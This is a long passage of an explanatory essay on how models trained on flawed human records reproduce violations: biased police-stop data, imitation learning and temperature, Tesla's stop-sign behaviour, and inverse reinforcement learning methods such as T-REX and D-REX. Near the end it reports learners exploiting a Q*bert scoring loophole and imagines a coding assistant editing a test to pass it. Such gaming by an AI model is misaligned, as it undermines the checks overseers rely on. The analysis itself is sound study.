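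Each group has 971 innocent people on the street. The model flags 1.6% of them in A and 7.8% in B, nearly five times as many, although the groups behave identically and the model passed its fairness test. The earlier baseless stops caused this by filling B's part of the record with innocent people who did not look suspicious, which increased the number of people in B the model could wrongly flag.

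Kallus and Zhou prove a general version. For each group, let Δ be the share of innocent people whom the model flags in the record minus the share it flags in the whole population. After the correction, the groups' rates in the population differ by

Δ_A − Δ_B,

so the correction works only if the record distorts both groups equally. If the old practice gave A more benefit of the doubt across the range of thresholds in use, the remaining unfairness falls on B, the group that the old practice already disadvantaged.

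They then trained a model on New York's stop records to choose whom to search, and adjusted it to target 11% of innocent people in every group. To estimate its effect on the whole city, they gave more weight to stops from combinations of precinct and race that the records underrepresented. The estimated rate stayed at 11% for white non-Hispanic people but rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. A stricter correction, which also equalised the share of armed people the model missed, narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

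These percentages depend on the assumption that, within each precinct and racial group, the people officers stopped resembled those they did not stop in every other input, including the reasons for suspicion. That is doubtful, because officers stop people partly for those reasons. In the bulge example, everyone in A would have counted as having a bulge under this weighting, so it would have shown no unfairness. The proof does not depend on the assumption, so the New York figures are best read as an illustration of the proof.

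### Bias in the decision to stop

*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) applies a similar argument to studies of police violence. Suppose officers in the example handcuff 10% of the people they stop from each group. The stop records would show equal treatment. But officers handcuff 10 of every 1,000 people they see from A and 40 of every 1,000 from B. The equal rates also hide a difference in how officers treat people after stopping them. Everyone stopped from A had a bulge, but only a quarter of those stopped from B did. If officers used handcuffs only when they suspected a weapon, the rate for B should have been lower.

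An analysis of New York police stops from 2003 to 2013 that ignores bias in the decision to stop implies that officers handcuffed 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race. Knox and colleagues correct for that bias and estimate about 56,000. Their correction raises the estimated share of uses of force against these groups that were discriminatory from 10% to 39%. It depends on the share of stops that would not have happened if the person had been white. Drawing on earlier research, including that of Goel and colleagues, they meant to set this share at 32% for Black people and 35% for Hispanic people. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026), in *Corrigendum*, report that a coding error applied 35% to both, which slightly changed some estimates but none of the conclusions. The method also assumes that the records contain every stop, but New York's monitor has found that many go unreported.

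Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, accept the problem and propose a simpler measure. They take the ratio of the two groups' risks of police violence among people who were stopped, and multiply it by a bias factor. This factor is the odds that a stopped person belongs to a minority, divided by the same odds among all the people police see. If minorities make up 80% of the people stopped and 25% of the people seen, the factor is (0.8/0.2) / (0.25/0.75) = 12. Even if police used force equally often against stopped people of both groups, a minority person they saw would face twelve times the risk. The paper's reanalysis of the New York data suggests that ignoring this selection may understate the effect of race by a factor of ten or more. But nobody counts the people police see and leave alone, so the researchers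 had to use population surveys and a national survey about police contacts to approximate whom police see.

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020), Gaebler, Cai and colleagues replied that researchers can measure bias in a second decision even if the first was biased. For instance, when a prosecutor reads an officer's report and decides whether to bring charges, researchers can ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently if the same report had described a person of another race. The officer's bias determined which reports reached the prosecutor, but it came before the prosecutor learned the person's race. The comparison is valid if, among arrested people with the same recorded facts, race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would have decided under either description. It would fail if, for example, prosecutors also saw witness statements that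 the researchers lacked, and those statements were more common in the cases of white people.

The two sides largely answer different questions. Knox and colleagues imagine that the person's race is different from the moment the officer first sees them, while Gaebler and colleagues imagine changing it only once the report exists. Someone who wants to know whether a prosecutor is even-handed can use the second approach. A finding that the prosecutor is even-handed is less reassuring to someone who trains a model on the charging decisions, because even if the prosecutor treats identical reports identically, the model may learn to recommend charges against people whom officers arrested without grounds.

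### Repairing an institution's records

The simplest repair is to drop the period of misconduct. This works only if the institution knows when the misconduct began and ended, and if its practice really changed. In New York, officers made 3,985 weapons stops in the last four months of 2013, after court rulings against the policy, down from 33,683 in the same months of 2012. The share that found a weapon rose from 3% to 11%. A model trained only on the later stops would have 88% fewer examples than one trained on the earlier stops, but the number of weapons found fell less sharply, from roughly 1,000 to 440. The new practice still had faults. If officers had made only the 3,985 stops that the model of Goel and colleagues ranked highest, the expected rate would have been 17%. St George's may have had no clean period to keep, since the panel was biased before the program was introduced, and the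 program made the first selection from 1982.

Changing the target requires an outcome that reflects what the official rule is about and doesn't depend on the judgement of the people suspected of breaking it. Whether someone is carrying a weapon comes fairly close. A medical school could predict which applicants will pass their exams, provided the examiners mark fairly. But it has exam results only for students it admitted, so the new target brings back the problem of selection.

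New data can solve that problem if the institution can observe people whom it would normally turn away. A medical school could interview a random sample of the applicants its program rejects and admit some of them. Police can't do the equivalent, because the law forbids random searches in most circumstances. Knox and colleagues instead propose research designs that collect data on encounters before an officer decides whether to stop someone, and they develop one such design for traffic stops. Kallus and Zhou's weighting method needs a sample of the whole population with the same inputs as the record. It also requires that, among people with the same inputs, being in the record is unrelated to the outcome. For traffic stops, researchers can compare daytime stops with stops after dark, when officers can't easily see a driver's race. Zhao and colleagues point out that this works only if the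 racial mix of drivers is the same at both times.

Withdrawing a model helps only if its replacement is better. At St George's, the obvious replacement was the panel that the program had imitated, whose decisions would be harder to check than the program's. The commission's recommendations therefore covered the selectors as well as the software. It recommended training staff in the risks of discrimination and giving no one person sole responsibility for any stage of selection. It also wanted the national application form to include a question about racial origin, because schools needed that information to compare the acceptance rates of different groups.

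## Does an imitator copy its demonstrators' violations or average them away?

The program at St George's gave every applicant with a non-European name the same penalty, whichever assessor would otherwise have read the form. Most records are less uniform, with some demonstrators breaking a rule, others following it, and many doing both on different days. A model trained on such a record could break the rule at the rate found in the record, hardly ever, or more often than any of its demonstrators did. The outcome depends largely on how common the violation is and on how developers turn the model's probabilities into actions.

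### Errors that lead to more errors

*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces behaviour cloning to work by Pomerleau in 1988. Training treats each recorded pair of situation and action separately, but once the model is in use, every action affects the next situation. If a car drifts slightly to the left, its view of the road is from an angle that its careful demonstrators never recorded. Its next steering decision is therefore less reliable and it may drift further, a problem called compounding error.

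Suppose a model makes the wrong decision once in 1,000 familiar situations. If it recovers every time, it will make 0.1 errors on average in 100 decisions. In the worst case, the first error takes it into unfamiliar territory, where it gets every later decision wrong. If ε is the chance of an error in a familiar situation, the average number of errors in N decisions is then roughly

εN²/2,

as long as εN is small. The exact figure is 4.9 errors for 100 decisions and 18.8 for 200, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the errors. Real systems usually do better, especially if the record shows demonstrators correcting their own mistakes.

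An imitator's errors can compound into violations that no demonstrator committed. A car trained to imitate human drivers may end up in the oncoming lane even if every driver in its training data stayed out of it.

### Learning chess from weak players

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that imitation also has a performance ceiling. The learner repeats its demonstrators' mistakes and cannot improve on them without a reward or another correcting signal. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this claim for demonstrators who all meet the same situations equally often. The model that best fits the record takes each action as often as the demonstrators do on average, so its expected score is the average of their scores and cannot be higher than the best of them.

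Developers can get around this limit without further training by lowering the temperature, a setting they choose for generating output. Under the usual definition, the software raises each action's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. As T falls, the most probable action gets a larger share of the total probability, and near zero the model almost always picks it, much as if the demonstrators had voted on what to do.

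If a chess player plays the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all 20 legal moves, the best move has a 43% probability and each of the others has 3%. A model that learned these frequencies and sampled at temperature 0.25 would play the best move more than 99.9% of the time. It would play far better than its only demonstrator because the demonstrator's mistakes, though frequent, were spread across many different moves.

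Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on human games. They used the public database of the chess site Lichess, which held about a billion games from January to October 2023. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others had caps of 1300 and 1500. The researchers did not give the models the rules, the players' ratings or a board. They rated each model by having it play 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish.

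At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 played at a level of about 1500, but they lost this advantage at higher temperatures. The improvement came from a small number of positions where weak players tend to blunder. For the model capped at 1000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. The model played Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at a temperature of 1.

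The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data lacked diversity. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but players rated 1500 share weaknesses, so they don't resemble 2000 players making random mistakes. In positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, moves became less varied as the rating cap rose. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just three caps and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

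That lack of repetition also puts the experiment outside the proof, which assumes that the record covers every situation the model will meet. Most chess positions after about move 15 are new. The models still played well enough to earn these ratings, so meeting situations outside the record does not always lead to the worst case of compounding error. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an internal representation that groups similar positions together.

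### Three ways to outperform the demonstrators

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the mechanism in the chess experiment skill denoising and adds two others, skill selection and skill generalisation. To study all three, the researchers invented facts about fictional people and places and simulated experts who each held some correct and some false beliefs about these facts. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs the experts wrote about them.

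In the denoising setting, every expert had the same share of correct beliefs, and their errors were independent. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most probable answer. The correct answer was usually the most probable, even with so little support, because the experts' wrong answers differed. When the model sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

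Selection can work even when non-experts share a misconception. It requires people to contribute more data on subjects they know well, as lawyers do on questions of law. For two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0.

Here r is how well a demonstrator does in a given situation, g is the probability that an example of that situation comes from that demonstrator, and E is the average over situations. So the better demonstrator has to supply more of the examples on average.

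This condition can easily fail for violations. Suppose a careful driver passes 100 empty stop signs and rolls through 20 of them, while a courier passes 400 and rolls through 280. The average of the two drivers' violation rates is 45%, but 60% of the examples in the record are violations, because the courier drives more and so contributes more examples.

Generalisation covers questions that no single demonstrator could answer. If one expert knows a fictional person's employer and another knows the city where that employer is based, the model might combine the two facts and name the city where the person works. A driving model might combine a traffic code with video of stop signs. But Abreu and colleagues had the experts write only correct facts in the generalisation experiments, so the results don't show whether a model would combine the traffic code with footage of drivers who ignore it.

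### When the majority breaks the rule

Lowering the temperature favours the most probable action, whether or not it is lawful. If demonstrators can only comply or violate, and a share q of them violate, a model that has learned these frequencies violates with probability

q^(1/T) / (q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T)).

The following figures are an illustration derived from this formula and not the results of an experiment.

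| Violations in the record | Model at T = 1 | Model at T = 0.5 | Model at T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 97% |

A low temperature removes rare violations and makes common ones more frequent. In the courier example, it would raise the 60% in the record to 84%. If both drivers had supplied the same number of examples, it would have lowered the 45% to 31%.

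The formula applies to each situation separately, and people often break a rule only in some situations. The drivers observed in Quebec, for example, rolled through far more often when there was no cross-traffic. At T = 0.25, a model that learned their habits and could tell the two situations apart would follow their practice of stopping mainly for cross-traffic more consistently than they did. It would roll through between 0.6% and 19% of the time with cross-traffic and at least 94% of the time without it.

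With more than two possible actions, a model can break a rule most of the time even if most of its demonstrators followed it. Suppose 40% of drivers roll through at the same speed, 30% stop at the line and 30% stop a little before it. At T = 0.25 the model rolls through 61% of the time, because the lawful drivers are divided between two actions. If instead 60% roll through, split evenly among three speeds, and the other 40% all stop in the same place, the model rolls through only 16% of the time.

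Some models predict a single number, such as a speed, instead of a probability for each action. If training minimises the squared error, the best prediction is the demonstrators' average. When 90% of drivers stop completely at a stop sign and 10% roll through at 5 miles per hour, that average is 0.5 miles per hour. The model would then commit a slight violation at every stop sign, even though most of the drivers stopped.

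A low temperature does not average over demonstrators whom the model can tell apart. Imagine that 30% of drivers roll through every stop sign and the other 70% always stop. If the model's input includes the last few minutes of driving and the car has just rolled through a sign, every driver in the data who did the same also rolled through the next one, so the model does too, at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues found signs that their chess model internally represented who was playing, although it received only the moves.

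### Better players and more lawful ones

The chess result shows that an imitator can outperform its demonstrators in skill. The experiment could not test what happens to violations, because Lichess accepts only legal moves and so the demonstrators never broke the rules of chess in the recorded games.

The vote can filter out blunders because they gain the player nothing and different players make different ones. But a violation usually has a purpose, such as saving time or passing a test, and many people discover the same shortcut independently. Their errors are then correlated, so denoising fails. Abreu and colleagues make a similar point about knowledge, noting that non-experts often share misconceptions.

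A model can still follow the rules more closely than any of its demonstrators if their violations are scattered, but it can do worse than all of them if they usually break the same rule. Suppose ten drivers each always break a different traffic rule and obey the other nine. Each rule is then broken 10% of the time in the record, and at T = 0.25 the model breaks each one about 0.02% of the time. If every driver instead rolls through 60% of empty stop signs, the model rolls through 84%.

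A model can also become more skilled while complying less. One that learns from many hurried drivers may steer more smoothly than any of them and still stop less often. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis combine imitation with reinforcement learning to outperform the demonstrators. This improves whatever the reward measures, so a reward for arriving quickly would favour rolling through stop signs. To improve compliance, developers need a reward that penalises violations, training data with fewer violations, or a method that infers what the demonstrators were trying to do.

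### Tesla and the stop sign

Tesla first wrote the drivers' habit into its software by hand, as a rolling-stop function that it disabled in 2022. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lists the conditions for a rolling stop. The function had to be switched on in the settings, every road at the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and visibility had to be good. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. These conditions closely resemble the rule that the Quebec drivers followed in practice. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla knew of no collisions that the function had caused.

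A larger recall followed in February 2023, covering 362,758 cars with the test version of the company's Full Self-Driving software (FSD). The regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour included failing to stop completely at stop signs, according to Fortune (2023).

Later that year Tesla showed version 12, its video-trained neural network. The company trained it to imitate good driving rather than average driving. In a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, quoted by Greenspun (2023), a project member explains that they used human driving only when people had "handled a situation well". Human labellers, many in Buffalo, New York, graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". The network needed at least a million clips before it worked well.

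Such a filter can remove clumsy driving but leave common violations in. Passengers give Uber drivers their star ratings, and they may well not mind a gentle rolling stop at an empty intersection.

Musk demonstrated version 12 of Tesla's FSD in a live stream in August 2023. Kothari (2023) reports in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* that the car slowed at one stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that according to Tesla's data, only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said the company had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. One failure to stop on a test drive is weak evidence of how often the system rolled through stop signs, but the need for special training suggests that ordinary imitation had not produced full stops reliably enough.

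Tesla's 0.5% is far below the rates observed in Quebec, perhaps because the company defined a stop more strictly. If the figure is right, the record contained 199 violations for every lawful stop, and no temperature setting would help. One remedy is to give the lawful examples more weight in training. For a model at a temperature of 0.25 to stop 97% of the time, lawful stops would need to make up 70% of the weighted record, so each would have to count about 460 times as much as a violation. This only indicates the scale of the problem, since Tesla's system may not choose its actions this way.

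Labelling can also push a system towards what drivers do in practice rather than what the written rules require. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* relays a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with 17 current and former labellers. Some said Tesla had told them to ignore signs that prohibit U-turns or turning right on red. Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs* quotes one former worker who thought the aim was for the car to drive "like a human would". These are the workers' allegations, and they do not show how often the finished system ignored such signs.

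More recent figures come from Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence the company assembled to get FSD approved in Europe. In tests in six cities between June and November 2025, the system passed 92.9% of 2,707 encounters with stop signs. Of the 24 types of encounter, only bus lanes had a lower pass rate. The system did better when the car had to yield to someone, passing 99.9% of encounters at cycle lanes and 100% of those with trams.

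This pattern fits a model that learned to avoid other road users more thoroughly than it learned the rules. The system may also have failed because it misread signs or lane markings, and electronic signs had a fairly low pass rate too. An encounter counted as a failure when the safety driver had to intervene for any reason, so a rolling stop that the driver let pass would have counted as a success. Tesla has also recorded about two million miles of driving by trained operators in Europe to use as training data, replacing some ordinary demonstrators with selected ones.

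Tesla's collision figures look better than its stop-sign results. On North American roads, Teslas using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on road type, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for weather, traffic density or time of day, and a human supervised the system throughout. If the advantage is real, FSD with a human supervisor is safer than human drivers, even though FSD still fails at some stop signs.

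Copied habits explain some of the reported violations much better than others. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes an investigation opened in October 2025 after 58 reports of cars breaking traffic law under FSD. Most involved running red lights or entering oncoming lanes. Drivers seldom do either on purpose, so a model that followed the majority of its demonstrators would avoid both. Misread signals or compounding error are more plausible causes, though NHTSA has not named a cause. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) lists 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports received by December.

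Speeding is more likely to be imitated. A September 2026 petition alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the limit in active school zones, and NHTSA is deciding whether to investigate (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). In Europe, Tesla has asked for permission to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic is faster. The company argues that this corrects for misread limits. Its evidence is 708 samples in which the car was above the detected limit. After Tesla excluded slow traffic, 680 samples remained, and in 98% of them the car was at or below the median speed of surrounding vehicles. That comparison measures how well the car follows the rule drivers follow in practice, but not how often it also broke the posted limit.

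## Can a learner recover the rule its demonstrators meant to follow?

A driver who rolls through a stop sign may have meant to stop and braked too late, or may have meant to save time. A model that copies the driver's actions treats both cases alike. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the demonstrators' goal, in the form of a reward function that makes sense of their recorded conduct, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train a model to pursue it. The model can therefore leave out the demonstrators' mistakes. It can also pursue the goal on roads that the record doesn't cover, where a model that copies actions has no examples to follow.

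### Reading aims from noisy choices

Demonstrators make mistakes, so the learner needs a model of how aims lead to actions. The usual one assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

P(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(βQ(s, b)).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions b. β measures the demonstrator's reliability. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows, the probability of picking the best action approaches 1.

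Suppose 70 of 100 drivers stop at an empty intersection and 30 roll through. The model then assigns stopping a value that is ln(70/30)/β, or about 0.85/β, higher than that of rolling. The learner concludes that drivers want to stop and sometimes slip, and a car that pursues this goal always stops. If 70 roll and 30 stop, the learner concludes the opposite and the car always rolls. With only two actions and one situation, IRL therefore has the same weakness as sampling at a low temperature, because it treats the majority's behavior as the intention.

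Evidence from several situations can improve a learner's inference, but it may not lead the learner to the official rule. Drivers who stop at a stop sign only when there is cross-traffic behave as if they want to save time without hitting anyone. A learner that infers this goal will follow the drivers' actual rule more skilfully than they do.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

The noisy-choice model assumes that errors are random, but people also err in systematic ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can infer without knowing how rational its demonstrator is. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner covers everything that turns aims into actions, including biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour, or policy, is then

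π = p(R).

Even if the learner already knows the person's policy perfectly, so that watching for longer adds nothing, it can't work out the person's reward function R. Every possible reward function fits the policy when paired with a suitable planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. For example, one such planner ignores the reward and always does what the person did. If the learner assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, its behaviour is at least half as bad as the worst possible behaviour under some possible reward function.

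Scientists often break ties between explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can generate it, so their description can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Some absurd explanations need only that description and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as any can be. One is that the person wanted nothing and acted this way regardless, and another is that the person wanted, at every moment, to do exactly what they did.

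A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's errors. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human aims would have to include such facts. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. Their result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language that abbreviates the sensible explanation to a single character.

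A learner also can't use simplicity to tell an aim from its opposite. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, they still fit it when both are reversed, and reversing them adds almost no code.

### One record, several officers

Suppose an officer sees 1,000 people a month, and specific facts connect 20 of them to a crime. The officer stops all 20 and 80 of the other 980. Each of the following explanations fits that record.

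| What the officer wanted | How the officer acted on it | What a learner with this goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| To stop people only on suspicion | Misjudged 80 people | Make 20 stops, all with grounds |
| To meet a quota of 100 stops | Succeeded | Make any 100 stops |
| To do exactly what the record shows | Succeeded | Repeat the record |
| Nothing | Acted out of habit | Anything, since it has no goal |
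| To stop only people without grounds | Usually did the opposite of what the aim required | Stop the 980 and leave the 20 alone |

The record gives no reason to dismiss the last three rows, though most readers will. The choice between the first two rows matters most in practice, because one produces a lawful system and the other an unlawful one. The officer's written reasons are weak evidence, because a Baltimore sergeant told a subordinate to make up a reason.

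More data can suggest a quota, but only if we assume that the officer's honest mistakes are independent of one another, which is a claim about the planner. Under that assumption, the number of groundless stops would vary by about nine from month to month, so a total of exactly 100 every month would suggest a quota.

Evidence from a change in circumstances is also ambiguous. After the court rulings in New York, officers made far fewer weapons stops and found weapons in a larger share of them. This suggests that officers could have chosen their stops better all along. But they may have misunderstood the law until the rulings, in which case they had always meant to follow it.

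People do often agree about each other's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which aims are likely and what counts as a mistake. A learner needs normative assumptions too. Methods for learning from flawed demonstrations differ mainly in who supplies them and how much work that takes.

### Ranking the demonstrations

One option is to have someone rank the demonstrations from worst to best. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that uses such a ranking. Standard inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, while T-REX looks for one that explains why some are better than others.

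The method takes short clips from two demonstrations and uses a neural network to predict a reward for each moment. Let R₁ be the total for the clip from the worse demonstration and R₂ the total for the other. Training minimises

−log [e^(R₂) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))],

which pushes R₂ above R₁. A second model then learns by reinforcement to maximise the predicted reward. The formula is the noisy-choice model again, but it now describes the person who ranks the demonstrations. The demonstrators may have had any aim at all, provided that the ranking follows the right standard.

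A single comparison can be enough in the officer's case. Suppose the reward gives g points for each stop with grounds and u points for each stop without, and a judge prefers a month with only the 20 justified stops to the month with all 100. Then 20g must exceed 20g + 80u, so u is negative, which rules out the quota. The comparison also rules out the officer who wanted nothing, because a reward of zero everywhere would make the two months equal.

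Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, with 12 demonstrations of each from partly trained game-playing models. They hid the score from the learner but used it to rank the demonstrations. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. In the eighth, Hero, it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. When paid online workers ranked the demonstrations from videos instead, they put 63% to 88% of pairs in the right order, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX worked with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order.

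These errors are unsystematic, but a judge who shares the demonstrators' habits makes the same error every time. New York's supervisors objected to far fewer stop reports than the court's monitor did, so rankings based on the supervisors' reviews would teach much of the rule officers followed in practice. Brown and colleagues also tried ranking demonstrations by age, assuming that a demonstrator who is still learning improves over time. If a recruit gradually learns to fill a quota, that ranking would favour the later, less lawful months.

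### Rankings made with noise

Ranking demonstrations takes work, and many old records are unranked. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) proposed D-REX, a four-step method for generating a ranking automatically, in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*.

1. Train a model to clone the demonstrators.
2. Let the clone act several times, replacing a share ε of its actions with random ones, and repeat this for different values of ε.
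3. Rank the resulting runs so that less noise counts as better.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, and train a new model to maximise it.

D-REX relies on the idea that a clone of someone who is trying to play well gets worse as its actions become more random. The learner can use this decline to infer what playing well means, and then play better than the demonstrator. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The table compares both methods on the games they share, but they learned from different demonstrations, so the scores don't show which method is better.

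| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration given to D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

The Q\*bert scores call for caution because they count exploits as success. Brown and colleagues report that D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In the same game, T-REX learned to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of its demonstrations. A learner that surpasses its demonstrators can therefore discover exploits they never used.

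D-REX assumes that the demonstrators were trying to do the right thing and that noise makes their conduct worse. Both assumptions fail if they broke the rule deliberately and well. Suppose 90% of drivers roll through an empty intersection and 10% stop, and the clone has learned these rates. If a random action is equally likely to be a stop or a roll, the share of full stops at noise level ε is

0.1(1 − ε) + 0.5ε = 0.1 + 0.4ε.

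The share of full stops rises from 10% without noise to 50% with pure noise. D-REX ranks the noisier drives lower, so it learns that full stops are bad. Random steering also causes more crashes, so D-REX would correctly learn that crashes are bad. The resulting car would avoid crashes but never stop at an empty intersection. If 90% of drivers had stopped and 10% had failed to by mistake, noise would have reduced the share of full stops, and D-REX would have learned to stop.

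A coding assistant that cheats by editing a test presents the same problem. Random changes usually ruin the edit, so noisy attempts fail the test and D-REX ranks them below the successful cheat. An assistant trained with D-REX would therefore learn to cheat more competently.

*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar objection, that disturbing a demonstration may not make it worse if it was already random or malicious. D-REX did poorly in the paper's experiments, which included demonstrations that were sometimes worse than random actions.

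### Scores and clean examples

People can also score how likely each demonstration is to be good, rather than rank demonstrations. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) defines a confidence score r as the probability that a recorded action came from an ideal demonstrator. The paper points out that scoring is often easier than demonstrating. Basketball fans, for example, can recognise good play that they couldn't produce. In one of the paper's methods, people score a small part of the record and a classifier predicts scores for the rest. The learner then imitates the whole record, weighting each action by r/α, where α is the average score.

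If reviewers give the officer's 20 justified stops a score of 0.95 and the other 80 a score of 0.05, weighting raises the share of justified stops from 20% to 19/23, or 83%. The remaining 17% is the combined weight of the 80 bad stops, which count slightly because the reviewers weren't certain they were bad. Weighting also can't supply conduct that never occurs in the record, such as a complete stop at a stop sign that every driver rolls through.

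Exact scores are hard to give, and a cautious reviewer may score the same action lower than an optimistic one. Zhang and colleagues therefore learn the weights from rankings. Their method imitates the weighted record, checks whether its inferred reward puts a few ranked demonstrations in the right order, and adjusts the weights to reduce ordering mistakes. They ranked only 5% of the demonstrations. The method had the highest average performance in two standard simulations and on two robot arms, one simulated and one real. Its lead over the next-best method was statistically significant in one of the simulations and on the real arm, but not in the other two tests (p = 0.14 and p = 0.10).

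A developer who has some trusted demonstrations can use them to judge the rest. *Skill Disentanglement for Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this for parts of a demonstration, because someone who makes one bad decision may do everything else well. The method, SDIL, first learns a set of short behaviours, or skills, from all the data. It rates a skill higher if it appears more in clean demonstrations than in flawed ones. It then learns from the clean set alone when to use each skill, and also trains the model away from low-rated actions in the flawed set.

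In a maze where the model had to fetch a key and open a door, plain cloning earned a reward of 83.4 from the clean demonstrations and 81.8 when flawed ones were added. SDIL, which could separate the good parts of the flawed data from the bad, went from 86.1 to 93.2 with the same addition. With a driving record, such a method might keep the drivers' smooth steering and discard their rolling stops.

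The clean sets in these experiments weren't small, though. The maze had 2,000 demonstrations of each kind, and a third test used hospital records of 6,630 clean and 3,573 flawed treatments. In the hospital data, "clean" meant that the patient recovered and "flawed" that the patient got worse or died. A doctor can follow every guideline and still lose a very ill patient, so this label doesn't identify doctors who broke a professional standard. To apply the method to misconduct, someone would have to review the conduct itself.

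### Beating the demonstrations on every measure

The methods that learn a reward combine everything that matters into a single number, so a model that maximises it may sacrifice one concern for another. In one experiment, T-REX learned to balance a pole on a cart almost perfectly but moved the cart around much more than the demonstrators had. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the theory that people often settle for acceptable results rather than the best ones. Its learner tries to do at least as well as the demonstrations on several measures at once, without learning how the demonstrators weighed them.

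Let f_k be the total of cost k over a whole run, such as a spacecraft's distance from its landing pad or how fast it spins. The learner minimises

Σ_k max(0, α_k[f_k(learner) − f_k(demonstration)] + 1),

where α_k sets the required margin. The sum is zero only if the learner beats the demonstration on every cost by at least 1/α_k. Anyone who cares about these costs, in whatever proportions, must then find the learner's run at least as good. This avoids part of the ambiguity in IRL, because the learner no longer has to infer the proportions. People still have to choose the costs, or rank demonstrations so that the model can learn them.

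Shah and colleagues scored each method by how often its runs were at least as good as a demonstration on every cost, relative to how often another demonstration was. In a simulated moon landing, the four versions of their method that practised in the simulator scored between 1.03 and 2.24, and no rival scored above 0.02. Results elsewhere were mixed. For a walking robot, plain cloning scored 8.73 and the best version of their method scored 2.15. When amateur players demonstrated the landings using a game controller, one version averaged a return of 193, compared with 173 for the players. Every rival method and several other versions of the new one had negative returns.

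A model can do better than its demonstrators on every measure and still break the law. If drivers roll through a stop sign at 5 miles per hour, a car that rolls through at 4 and arrives slightly sooner beats them on both speed at the line and travel time, but the law requires a speed of 0. Comparing the model with its demonstrators can't reveal that requirement unless some of them met it.

### Combining demonstrations with a test

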